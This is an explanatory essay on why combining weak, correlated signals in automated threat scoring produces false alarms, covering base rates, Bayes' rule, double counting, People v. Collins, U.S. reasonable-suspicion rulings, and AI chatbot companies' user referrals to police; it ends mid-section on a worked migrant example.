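# False alarms from combining weak signals in automated threat assessment

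## Threat scores, false alarms and base rates

Automated threat assessment uses software to estimate, from records about a person, how likely that person is to commit violence, crime or fraud. Police forces have used it to list residents they expect to be involved in a shooting. Benefit and tax agencies use it to choose whose claims to investigate, border agencies to screen air passengers, and banks to spot stolen cards. Companies that run AI chatbots now screen their users in much the same way and report some of them to the police.

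These systems use quite different data and mathematics, but nearly all of them work in four steps. They collect signals, which are recorded facts about a person used as evidence, such as a recent change of address. They combine the signals into a threat score, which may be a number or a category like "high risk". They compare the score with a threshold, and if the score passes it, they produce a flag, which is the decision to single that person out. Then someone acts on the flag by opening an inquiry, stopping a payment, closing an account or calling the police.

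OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes one such system at the company behind ChatGPT. Classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists search what users write and do for signals. Trained staff then review the flagged accounts in context. They can dismiss the flag or ban the user, and if they see an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies law enforcement. The post explains that signals are combined because a message that looks harmless alone can look worrying as part of a pattern across a long conversation. Much of the evidence in threat assessment consists of similarly weak signals, each of which, taken alone, leaves the chance of a real threat very low. Whether many weak signals together can justify a confident verdict is a question about probability, and the analysis starts with a single signal.

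### What a single signal is worth

Suppose a system screens a population in which a few people are real threats and the rest are innocent. The base rate is the share of the population who are real threats. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent people whom the system flags, and each of those flags is a false alarm. Precision is the share of flagged people who are real threats. A system can have a very low false-positive rate and still have very low precision, because the two are measured over different groups. They are easy to confuse because both describe how often the system is wrong.

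The strength of a signal is its likelihood ratio: how many times more common the signal is among real threats than among innocent people. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes a simple form if one writes chances as odds:

odds of a threat after the signal = odds of a threat before the signal × likelihood ratio

or, with T for "is a real threat" and S for "has the signal",

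P(T | S) / P(not T | S) = [P(T) / P(not T)] × [P(S | T) / P(S | not T)]

In an invented example, one person in 10,000 is a real threat, so the odds before any evidence are 1 to 9,999. Thirty per cent of real threats have recently changed address, compared with 10 per cent of innocent people. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, and the odds that someone who has recently moved is a threat are 3 to 9,999. The move triples the probability from 0.01 per cent to 0.03 per cent, so it is good evidence, but the probability is still far too low to justify acting on it.

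People tend to ignore how likely something was before they saw the evidence. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described Steve, a shy and tidy man with a passion for detail, and asked whether he was more likely to be a librarian or a farmer. Most people choose librarian. But the United States has more than 20 male farmers for every male librarian, so the description would have to be over 20 times as common among male librarians as among male farmers for librarian to be the better guess.

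### A detector that is right 99 per cent of the time

*An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, by the digital-rights group epicenter.works, uses Kahneman's example of Steve to criticise airline passenger screening, then adds a standard example with larger numbers. In that example, a city of 1,000,000 people contains 100 terrorists, and a surveillance system flags 99 per cent of the terrorists and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The system therefore flags 99 terrorists and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent residents. Of the 10,098 people flagged, 99 are terrorists, a precision of just under 1 per cent.

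The odds form gives the same result. Before the flag, the odds that a person is a terrorist are 1 to 9,999. A flag is 99 times as common among terrorists as among the innocent, so after the flag the odds are 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101. The flag raises the chance almost a hundredfold, but the flagged person is still almost certainly innocent. A calibrated system, meaning one whose stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, would give these people a probability of about 1 per cent.

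The 99 per cent is the share of terrorists whom the detector flags. The base-rate fallacy is to read it as the chance that a flagged person is a terrorist. A police officer responding to a flag needs to know that chance, which nobody can calculate without the base rate. The table applies the same detector to populations with different base rates.

| Base rate | Odds before the flag | Odds after the flag | Precision |
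|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | about 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | 1 to 101 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 to 999,999 | about 1 to 10,100 | 0.01% |

The top row helps explain why the mistake is easy to make. If a developer tests the detector on a sample that is half threats and half innocent people, the precision really is 99 per cent. In real use, threats make up a much smaller share of the people screened, so the precision is lower.

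Austria's passenger screening, which began in early 2019, produced about 490 hits a day that needed further checking, according to the government office in charge. By 14 May the office had received 7,633,867 records and confirmed 51 matches, and airport staff had intervened in 30 cases. On those figures, roughly one hit in a thousand was confirmed, and a confirmed match does not prove a threat. epicenter.works campaigns against the scheme, but the figures are the government's.

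### Computer break-ins and terrorists

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the base-rate argument to software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. Its hypothetical example is a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions.

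On this network, a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 means 100 false alarms a day against at most two true ones, a precision of about 2 per cent. Raising precision to two-thirds requires a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and a detector that misses nothing. At that rate, a more realistic detector that catches 70 per cent of intrusions has a precision of 58 per cent. Precision therefore depends far more on how rarely the software flags innocent activity than on how many intrusions it catches.

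Axelsson also worried about the people who answer the alarms. Research on operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people lose faith in an alarm well before it is wrong half the time, though he noted that nobody had run the experiment on security staff. When he compared his requirement with published test results, several detectors had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, while a few came close to meeting it. His argument puts a number on how accurate a detector must be, and the requirement is usually far stricter than intuition suggests. But he acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption, so the argument doesn't prove that detecting rare events is impossible. Erbacher and colleagues (2022) returned to the problem two decades later in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, and urged researchers to study false alarms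 as closely as successful detections.

Sageman (2021), in *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate*, put the base rate in Western countries at about 3 new global jihadist terrorists per 100 million people a year. Run over 100 million people, the 99 per cent detector would very probably flag all three, along with about a million others. For a flagged person to have even a 50 per cent chance of being a terrorist, the flag would have to be about 33 million times as common among terrorists as among everyone else. Even if Sageman's estimate were too low by a factor of ten, it would still have to be about 3 million times as common. Sageman, a former CIA operations officer, added that the false alarms from such indicators are mostly open sympathisers who share the terrorists' views but never turn to violence. He argued that pursuing them wastes resources and leads to unfair harassment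 and prosecution.

An obvious way to reduce false alarms is to search a smaller group. The Intercept's *Misunderstanding Terrorism* (2017) recounts how Sageman tested that idea in an earlier book. He counted 22 jihadist terrorists a year among roughly 700 million people in the West, then imagined police applying a profile only to the 25 million Muslims among them. If the profile caught every terrorist and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the innocent, police would jail all 22 terrorists and 250,000 innocent Muslims. Narrowing the search raised the base rate 28-fold but still left more than 11,000 false alarms for each terrorist, all of them within a single religious minority.

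### When a poor flag is still worth having

A low-precision flag can still be useful, depending on what happens after it is raised. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2005) noted in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror* that a false alarm about a stolen credit card leads only to a phone call, which customers don't resent so long as it is rare. The base rate was also fairly high, as about 1 per cent of American cards were stolen and misused each year. A more recent example, where a false alarm is annoying but reversible, is ChatGPT's age prediction, which estimates from behaviour and other signals whether a user is under 18. According to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, an adult whom the system wrongly moves to the restricted teenage version can confirm their age and leave it.

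An inexpensive second check can also rule out most of the innocent people who were flagged. In the city of a million, the base rate is about 1 in 100 among those flagged, compared with 1 in 10,000 across the whole city. If investigators then apply a separate check that is just as accurate and based on fresh evidence, they end up with about 98 terrorists and 100 innocent people. This is the best argument for screening in stages, and OpenAI's sequence of software, reviewers and in-depth investigation follows the same logic. But the evidence must be fresh, because a reviewer who rereads the records that produced the flag may add very little.

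The defence also fails when there are too many flags to check. Schneier imagined a system that searches a trillion events a year, such as calls, emails and purchases, for signs of ten terrorist plots, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Police would face 27 million false alarms a day. That figure is somewhat unfair, since it treats every flagged event as a separate case. His assumptions imply a population of about 270 million, so a system that scored each person once a year would produce 2.7 million false alarms a year. That is thousands of times fewer, but still far too many to check for the sake of finding ten plots.

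It also fails when the next step is itself a serious harm. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) describes a Brazilian farmer whom police arrested after OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI. The authorities accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has also reported a user, a Florida woman who now faces a felony charge, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). Neither case is known to be a false alarm, but they show that a referral can lead to much more than a phone call, including detention or a felony charge, before any court has decided anything.

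Missed threats also cause harm, which pushes thresholds down. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the Canadian community of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting police to an account that the company had banned before the attack there. Some referrals are plainly right. The Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a man in Florida who repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend, and who pleaded guilty after OpenAI reported him. He had named a deadline and a method, which is strong evidence, so the arithmetic of weak signals has little bearing on his case.

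Nobody outside OpenAI can say how often its referrals are right overall. As Rijo points out, OpenAI disclosed neither how many users or conversations its 200-odd referrals came from nor how many referrals led to charges. A low false-positive rate would not show that the referrals were usually right. If all 200 were mistakes, drawn from, say, 500 million innocent users, the false-positive rate would be 1 in 2.5 million and the precision would be zero.

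Acting on every alarm costs too much, but ignoring alarms makes the detector pointless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies that respond to this dilemma by waiting for further signals before acting. This is sensible, and most threat assessment tries to do it. The result then depends on how the system combines the signals. The usual method is to multiply their likelihood ratios, but real signals often violate the condition that makes this valid, which is that they are independent of one another both when there is a threat and when there is none.

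### Two meanings of "conjunction"

Signals that occur together in one person's record form a conjunction. For example, a man's record might show that he moved recently, sends money abroad and has two phones. Each of these is an observed fact, and the probability of a threat given all three can rightly be higher than it would be given any one alone.

The conjunction fallacy is the separate error of judging "A and B" more probable than "A", which is impossible because every case of both is also a case of A. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, studied how people judge claims whose truth they don't know. In their best-known experiment, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Of 142 students, 85 per cent thought it more probable that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was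 a bank teller.

Other psychologists have objected that the error may come from the wording, since in ordinary conversation "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" suggests one who is not a feminist. The objection has some force, but 57 per cent of participants still made the error when Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement. The error is much rarer when participants estimate numbers of people instead of probabilities, which is a good reason to work base-rate problems with a city of a million residents.

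One of their experiments resembles threat assessment. Students read about Mr P., a mild-mannered but secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, now under police investigation, and ranked what the police might conclude. For one group, the list included "Mr. P. killed one of his employees", while for the other, that item continued "to prevent him from talking to the police". Adding the motive excludes killings done for any other reason, so it can only lower the probability. Yet 50 per cent of the students who saw the motive ranked the killing as more likely than Mr P. being a drug addict, compared with 23 per cent of those who did not see it. Experience gives little protection against this error. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul, two comparable groups, made up mostly of professional analysts, estimated the probability of future events. One group gave a higher probability to a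 Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations with Washington than the other gave to the break alone.

A detailed story of this kind makes it easier to misjudge signals that occur together. Suppose an analyst writes that the man with the new address moved to avoid surveillance, sends money to accomplices and keeps a second phone for contacting them. The records show the address, the transfers and the phone, but the analyst has guessed their purposes. Each guess makes the account more convincing even though it makes it less probable. Tversky and Kahneman described the same effect in lawyers who fill gaps in a case with a supposed motive. Once the facts fit a story, the fit feels like corroboration, and the analyst can easily forget to ask how often the same facts occur together among innocent people. A man who has just moved abroad for work also has a new address,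 sends money home, and may well keep a second phone for calling his family.

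## Adding up signals that are not independent

The likelihood ratio of a combination of signals is the share of real threats who have all of the signals, divided by the share of innocent people who have all of them. Multiplying the signals' separate likelihood ratios is sure to give this ratio only if the signals are independent both among real threats and among innocent people, a condition called conditional independence. When that condition fails, the product can be far too high or far too low.

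If two signals each appear in 30 per cent of real threats and 10 per cent of innocent people, each has a likelihood ratio of 3, and multiplying the two ratios gives 9. The table shows the true likelihood ratio of the pair under four patterns of overlap between the signals.

| How the two signals occur | Real threats with both | Innocent people with both | Likelihood ratio of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
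| Independently in both groups | 9% | 1% | 9 |
| Always together in both groups | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Always together among real threats, independently among innocent people | 30% | 1% | 30 |
| Independently among real threats, always together among innocent people | 9% | 10% | 0.9 |

In the last row, two signals that are each evidence of a threat on their own become slight evidence against one when they appear together. Working out which row applies requires data on how often the signals occur together, not just data on each signal separately. The common methods of combining signals differ in how much of this co-occurrence data they use.

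### Four ways to combine signals

The simplest method is a point sheet. An analyst lists some signals, gives each a number of points, and flags anyone whose total passes a threshold. If every signal is worth one point, the sheet becomes a rule such as "any five of these twelve". A signal adds the same points whatever else is in the record, so signals that overlap each count in full.

Naive Bayes starts with the base-rate odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each signal. It is called "naive" because it assumes the signals are conditionally independent, which seldom holds in practice, as Domingos and Pazzani (1997) noted in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so naive Bayes is also a point sheet, with the logarithms of the likelihood ratios as points and a starting total that reflects the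 base rate. Although the points come from data, the total is not corrected for overlap between signals.

Logistic regression also adds up weighted signals, but it fits all the weights together, using past cases whose outcome is known. If two signals are copies of each other, they share the weight of one signal, whereas naive Bayes would count both in full. Logistic regression does not need conditional independence, but its basic form assumes that a signal multiplies the odds by the same factor whichever other signals are present. It therefore can't represent either of the last two rows of the table unless the analyst adds a separate term for the pair.

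Tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, often hundreds, can learn such patterns without help. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether they moved in the past year and then whether they have a second phone. A person's score is the share of past cases with the same answers that were real threats. Because a later question applies only to people who gave a particular answer to an earlier one, a tree can learn that two signals are harmless together even though each is mildly worrying alone.

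This flexibility requires a lot of data. Ten yes-or-no signals make 1,024 possible combinations, and if real threats are rare, most combinations will contain few known threats or none. Zadrozny and Elkan met this problem in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers* (2001), which used records of 95,412 past donors to a charity, about 5 per cent of whom gave again. An uncorrected decision tree produced scores from 0 to 100 per cent. They pulled each score towards the base rate, most strongly on branches with few cases, which narrowed the range to between 2 and 10 per cent. With their settings, a branch containing three past cases, all of them donors, scores about 6 per cent instead of 100.

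### Ten signals with a likelihood ratio of 3

Suppose again that one person in 10,000 is a real threat, and that a system finds ten signals in someone's record, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. Naive Bayes multiplies these ratios to get 59,049. This raises the odds that the person is a threat from 1:9,999 to about 5.9:1, a probability of just over 85 per cent.

That verdict depends on an unstated assumption about how rare the combination is. If each signal occurs in 10 per cent of innocent people and the signals are independent, all ten would occur together in one innocent person in 10 billion, and in about six real threats in a million. In a country of 100 million people, 10,000 of them threats, the expected number of people with all ten signals is about 0.07. Finding even a few dozen such people is therefore strong evidence that the signals are not independent and that the system's 85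 per cent figure is wrong.

The calculation also assumes that the system looked for only those ten signals. Suppose it looked for 50 of the same kind and found ten. Any given signal is missing in 70 per cent of real threats and 90 per cent of innocent people, so each missing signal has a likelihood ratio of 0.78. Forty missing signals cut the combined ratio from 59,049 to about 2.5. A proper naive Bayes calculation includes the missing signals, but a point sheet that only adds points for signals that are present leaves them out.

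How much does dependence matter? Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits tend to be "remarkably low". The formula is simple when the signals follow normal distributions (bell curves) and every pair has the same correlation, r. Then k signals are worth

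k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

independent signals. Equivalently, one adds up the logarithms of the separate likelihood ratios and divides the total by 1 + (k − 1)r.

The divisor comes from the way noise accumulates. Adding k signals together makes the gap between the average threat and the average innocent person k times as wide. If the signals are independent, the variance of the total (its random spread) is also k times as large. If they are correlated, their errors tend to go in the same direction, and the variance is k[1 + (k − 1)r] times as large. The strength of the evidence is the square of the gap divided by the variance, so combining correlated signals multiplies it by k/[1 + (k − 1)r].

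| Correlation between any two signals | Independent signals that the ten are worth | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 59,049 | 85.5% |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | about 23,800 | 70% |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | about 1,950 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | about 324 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | about 19 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.03% |

A correlation of 0.1 is easy to miss. If two yes-or-no signals each occur in 10 per cent of innocent people, a correlation of 0.1 means that 1.9 per cent have both, compared with 1 per cent if the signals were independent. Yet across ten signals it lowers the probability in this example from 85 per cent to 3 per cent. Collecting more signals of the same kind may not help much, because any number of signals with correlation r provides no more evidence than 1/r independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the limit is 3.3 independent signals, and the probability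 cannot exceed 0.4 per cent.

The formula assumes that the signals are normally distributed, equally variable and equally informative, and that every pair has the same correlation, both among innocent people and among real threats. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows that the formula is exact under these assumptions. Real threat signals are mostly yes-or-no facts, and some pairs overlap heavily while others do not overlap at all. So an agency could not simply apply the formula to its own scores, but the formula does show how sensitive the 85 per cent figure is.

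Exact results for yes-or-no evidence are similar. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each is right 65 per cent of the time. They are worth three if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and one if they are pure copies. The formula for normally distributed signals gives 1.88 and 1.36 for the two middle cases, so it slightly overestimates their worth here.

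### Copies and common causes

Double counting means treating signals that share a source or a cause as separate evidence. Shared sources are the easier problem, because someone who notices the duplicates can delete them. For example, a tax office, a bank and a phone company may each record the same change of address, which gives a database three entries for one move.

A common cause is harder to spot. A man who loses his job may fall behind on rent, sell his car and move in with a relative. These are true and separate facts, so none looks like a duplicate, but they all follow from the lost job. Recent migration is another common cause, and it affects whole groups of people at once.

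Bara gives the example of three analysts who predict that a firm will default. In one version, the first has read the audited accounts, the second has payment data from the firm's banks and the third has interviewed its suppliers. In the other, all three have read the same credit-rating report and written it up differently. The predictions may look equally well supported in both cases, and Bara proves that in general nobody can distinguish such cases without knowing where each analyst's report came from. Language models can double count too. In an experiment with them, Bara treated repeated readings of one document as independent. As the number of readings rose from 1 to 32, the share of the resulting ranges that contained the true value fell from 94 to 26 per cent.

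### One in 12 million

The best-known courtroom example of multiplying probabilities without justification began in June 1964, when someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Witnesses described a blonde woman running away, and one saw her leave in a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Police arrested a married couple, Malcolm and Janet Collins, who roughly fitted the description. But the identifications were weak, because Brooks could not identify Janet and had never seen the driver.

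The prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain the product rule, which says that the probability of several independent events occurring together is the product of their separate probabilities. He then supplied figures of his own:

- partly yellow car: 1 in 10
- man with a moustache: 1 in 4
- woman with a ponytail: 1 in 10
- woman with blonde hair: 1 in 3
- Black man with a beard: 1 in 10
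- interracial couple in a car: 1 in 1,000

These multiply to 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor invited the jury to conclude that the couple had only that chance of being innocent, and the jury convicted them.

In *People v. Collins* (1968), the California Supreme Court reversed Malcolm Collins's conviction. The prosecutor had offered no evidence for any of the six figures or proof that the traits were independent. The court observed that most men with beards probably also have moustaches, so multiplying the two figures counted much the same fact twice. If every bearded man had a moustache, the moustache would add no information and the result would be 1 in 3 million.

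The court's other main objection holds even if the 1 in 12 million is correct. That figure is the chance that a random couple has all six traits, and a big city has a great many couples. Given that one matching couple exists, the court asked how likely it is that there is at least one more. If p is the chance that a random couple matches and N is the number of couples who could have been there, the answer is

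[1 − (1 − p)^N − Np(1 − p)^(N−1)] / [1 − (1 − p)^N]

With N at 12 million, this comes to more than 40 per cent. The court conceded that nobody could determine N, and the result depends on it considerably. With 4 million couples, the same formula gives about 16 per cent, which is still far too high for proof beyond reasonable doubt if the match is the only evidence.

If any of 12 million couples could have committed the robbery, the odds against a particular couple start at about 12 million to 1. A match with a likelihood ratio of 12 million brings those odds to even, so the match alone leaves a 50 per cent chance that the Collinses were the robbers. There was other evidence against them, including that Malcolm had fled out of the back door when police arrived. The court ordered a new trial without finding him innocent.

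The California Supreme Court said in *People v. Collins* that it had no general objection to mathematics in court. In *People v. Soto* (1999), it accepted the product rule for DNA matches because population geneticists generally accept it. Geneticists can measure how often genetic markers occur, separately and together, whereas the prosecutor in Collins's trial had made up his numbers in the courtroom.

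### The case for adding up innocent facts

Weak signals are still worth combining. Ten independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would justify a probability of 85 per cent, and someone who dismissed each one as innocent on its own would miss a probable threat. American courts have mostly taken this view when deciding whether police may briefly stop someone. A stop requires "reasonable suspicion", which is much less than showing that the person is more likely guilty than not.

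Andrew Sokolow flew from Honolulu to Miami in July 1984. Drug Enforcement Administration agents knew that he had paid $2,100 for two tickets from a roll of $20 bills and had checked no luggage. He had spent 48 hours in Miami, a city known as a source of drugs, although the round trip takes 20 hours. His name did not match the listing for his phone number, and he seemed nervous. The agents stopped him on his return and found 1,063 grams of cocaine. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the stop 7–2. It held that each fact was consistent with innocent travel but that together they amounted to reasonable suspicion.

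The decision overturned a lower court, which had divided the evidence into two kinds. Under its test, facts such as paying cash or carrying no checked luggage counted only alongside some sign of ongoing crime, and only if the government had data showing that the combination did not describe significant numbers of innocent people. Requiring a sign of ongoing crime is hard to defend, since enough weak evidence can outweigh one strong piece. Requiring data was reasonable, because the likelihood ratio of a combination depends on how often innocent travellers show it. The Supreme Court dropped both requirements and relied on its own sense of what is ordinary. For example, it was confident that most business travellers don't pay for tickets in cash.

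The U.S. Supreme Court went further in the same direction, this time unanimously, in *United States v. Arvizu* (2002). A Border Patrol agent had stopped a minivan on a remote dirt road in Arizona and found more than 100 pounds of marijuana. A lower court listed ten factors behind the stop and gave seven little or no weight because each had an innocent explanation. The Supreme Court rejected this as "divide-and-conquer analysis". It noted that slowing down at the sight of an officer may mean nothing on a busy San Francisco highway but be unusual on an empty desert road. In other words, a signal's likelihood ratio depends on its setting.

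That reasoning is sound, but some of the ten factors were not independent of each other. The driver slowed down, sat stiffly and did not look at the agent, and all three could have had a single cause, such as unease at seeing a Border Patrol car. The van's route and timing were much better corroboration, because sensors in the road had detected the van before the agent saw the driver.

The newest statement of the rule is the U.S. Supreme Court's *District of Columbia v. R.W.* (2026). An officer stopped a driver at two in the morning after two passengers had run from the car as soon as police arrived and the driver had begun to reverse with a rear door still open. The majority faulted a lower court for disregarding the passengers' flight, and repeated an earlier remark that "the whole is often greater than the sum of its parts". If one adds up the logarithms of likelihood ratios, the whole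 is greater than the sum when signals cluster among the guilty, and less when they cluster among the innocent. Driving off with a door open is probably a good example of the first case, since it looks much worse when the passengers have just fled from police. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that any readable analysis has to go through the factors one by one before weighing them together, and that the majority had done so itself.

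Justice Thurgood Marshall made the best-known attack on this way of reasoning in his *Sokolow* dissent. The agents had stopped Sokolow because he matched a "drug courier profile", a list of traits that the DEA taught its officers to look for. Marshall listed traits that the authorities had cited as typical of couriers in earlier cases, and many contradicted one another. Suspects had left the plane first, last or in the middle. They had one-way or round-trip tickets, carried no luggage or new suitcases, travelled alone or with a companion, and acted nervously or too calmly.

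Every passenger leaves the plane first, last or in between, so those three facts cannot all be more common among couriers than among innocent travellers. If one has a likelihood ratio above 1, at least one of the others must have a ratio below 1 and should count in the traveller's favour. An agent who treats all three as suspicious will find a signal in every passenger. Marshall's list shows that a stop can look well supported afterwards if nobody wrote down in advance what would count as suspicious. It does not prove that any single agent treated all three as suspicious, because the cases came from different airports and years.

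Sokolow and Arvizu were both carrying drugs, which is why they had convictions or charges to contest. Innocent travellers whom agents stop rarely appear in such cases, so the decisions contain no evidence about how often the same combinations produce false alarms. Marshall similarly wrote that it is easy to forget that the rules protect "the innocent and the guilty alike".

### When a good ranking is enough

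Naive Bayes remained popular despite its false assumption because it often worked. Domingos and Pazzani tested it on 28 datasets, covering subjects from credit to heart disease, and it was more accurate than a well-known decision-tree program on 19 of them. The degree of dependence between signals explained almost none of the difference in accuracy. Domingos and Pazzani argued that choosing the likelier of two answers doesn't require an accurate probability. If an answer's true probability is 51 per cent and naive Bayes puts it at 99 per cent, it still chooses the likelier answer.

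This defence works only when the true probability and the score fall on the same side of the threshold. When threats are rare, overconfidence can easily push a score across it. In the ten-signal example with a correlation of 0.1, the true probability is 3 per cent but naive Bayes gives 85 per cent, so a system that flags anyone above 50 per cent would wrongly flag this person.

Zadrozny and Elkan described the same weakness. Signals tend to be positively correlated, so naive Bayes pushes most scores too close to 0 or 1, but it still tends to rank people in roughly the right order. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* reports a similar pattern in boosted decision trees, which rank cases well but give distorted probabilities.

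A good ranking is enough if an agency has the staff to check, say, 200 cases a month, each check costs about the same and does little harm, and nobody reads the score as a probability. The agency can then check the 200 highest-ranked cases and ignore the scores themselves. A ranking isn't enough when the decision depends on how likely a threat is. In Zadrozny and Elkan's example, a letter asking for a donation costs 68 cents. It is worth sending to someone who would give $10 only if the chance of a gift exceeds 6.8 per cent, or 3.4 per cent for someone who would give $20. The sender therefore needs to know each person's chance of giving, which a ranking doesn't provide. An agency deciding whether to arrest someone or only phone them likewise needs to know how likely the threat is.

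The ranking can also be wrong if signals overlap more for some people than for others. Suppose one man has ten signals with a correlation of 0.3 and another has four independent ones, and each signal has a likelihood ratio of 3. Naive Bayes gives the first man a combined ratio of 59,049 and the second 81, but accounting for the correlation reduces the first man's ratio to about 19. The second man is therefore the more likely threat, yet he ranks far lower. Rescaling the scores afterwards cannot correct the order as long as higher scores still map to higher probabilities.

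### Combining signals when nobody knows the correlation

Engineers who track aircraft and robots have a similar problem. Two tracking stations may each estimate an aircraft's position after exchanging data so often that nobody can tell how much data the estimates share. Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues, in *Decentralized Data Fusion*, call this reuse of information "data incest". A standard remedy is covariance intersection, which combines two estimates cautiously enough to avoid overconfidence, whatever the correlation between them.

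For a single quantity, the method is easy to state. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by its variance. If two estimates are independent, their precisions add up. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the precisions instead, with weights that sum to 1:

1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

P₁ and P₂ are the variances of the two estimates, P is the variance of the result, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains that if neither estimate overstates its accuracy, the combined one won't either. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that this is the best possible bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown, though not necessarily for three or more.

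Covariance intersection loses some evidence in exchange for this safety. It averages the precisions of the two estimates, and an average cannot exceed the larger value, so for a single quantity the method does no better than keeping the better estimate and discarding the other. In *Safe Fusion*, Gustafsson and Hendeby describe discarding the weaker estimate as the very conservative option. Covariance intersection improves on that option when the estimates cover several quantities and have different strengths, as when one station measures distance well and the other measures direction well.

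Threat signals are different from position estimates, but roughly the same idea applies if one averages the logarithms of the likelihood ratios instead of adding them, as naive Bayes does. Ten signals with a ratio of 3 then have a combined ratio of 3, and the probability of a threat is 0.03 per cent. If the signals are in fact independent, the correct probability is 85 per cent, and the cautious system misses a probable threat. Averaging also does not guarantee against overstating the threat here, because two signals that each have a ratio of 3 can have a joint ratio of 0.9 if they always occur together in innocent people.

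Shao and colleagues tested a related rule, which counts only the first report from each source. Their test used two sources with three reports each. The rule gave exactly the right probability when the reports were copies, but was typically off by 21 percentage points when they were independent.

An agency that knows something about where its signals come from can do better than either extreme by counting signals with a known common source or cause as one, and multiplying likelihood ratios only across groups it has good reason to think are independent. If the ten signals fall into three such groups, the combined likelihood ratio is 27 and the probability of a threat is about 0.3 per cent. This estimate is probably somewhat too low, because signals within a group usually carry a little separate information.

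## Why the false alarms fall on one population

An agency can group signals by their common cause only if it knows the cause, and the records often leave it out. *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (2013) gives a medical example in which certain symptoms are more common among older patients, whether or not they are ill. A program that ignores age will often find these symptoms together and count each one as separate evidence of disease, so many of its false alarms will involve healthy older people.

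The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made the idea a general principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets out. If two events occur together more often than chance predicts, and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. Among cases where that cause is the same, the two events are independent.

Recent migration, poverty and night work can each produce several weak signals in the same person. A night-shift worker, for instance, makes calls and withdraws cash while most people are asleep. A combination of signals that is rare in the whole population can therefore be common within one group. A system that judges the combination by its overall rarity will flag innocent members of that group.

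### Five signals in a million people

Suppose a population of 1,000,000 people includes 50,000 recent migrants and 100 real threats. Migrants are no more likely than anyone else to be threats, so 5 of the threats are migrants and 95 are not. A system checks for five signals and flags anyone who has all of them. Each signal occurs in 40 per cent of innocent migrants, 5 per cent of other innocent people and 60 per cent of real threats. The signals are independent within each of these three groups.

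The designer of the system knows only how common each signal is among innocent people as a whole:

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 5% = 6.75%

Each signal therefore has a likelihood ratio of 60/6.75, or 8.9. The designer assumes that the signals are independent across the whole population and calculates that 1.4 innocent people in a million have all five (0.0675⁵). About 7.8 of the 100 real threats have all five (100 × 0.6⁵), so the designer expects a precision of 85 per cent. The table compares the designer's estimates with the actual results.

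| | Innocent people flagged | Real threats flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer expects | 1.4 | 7.8 | 85% |
| What happens | 512 | 7.8 | 1.5% |
| – among recent migrants | 512 | 0.4 | 0.08%, or 1 in 1,300 |
| – among everyone else | 0.3 | 7.4 | 96% |

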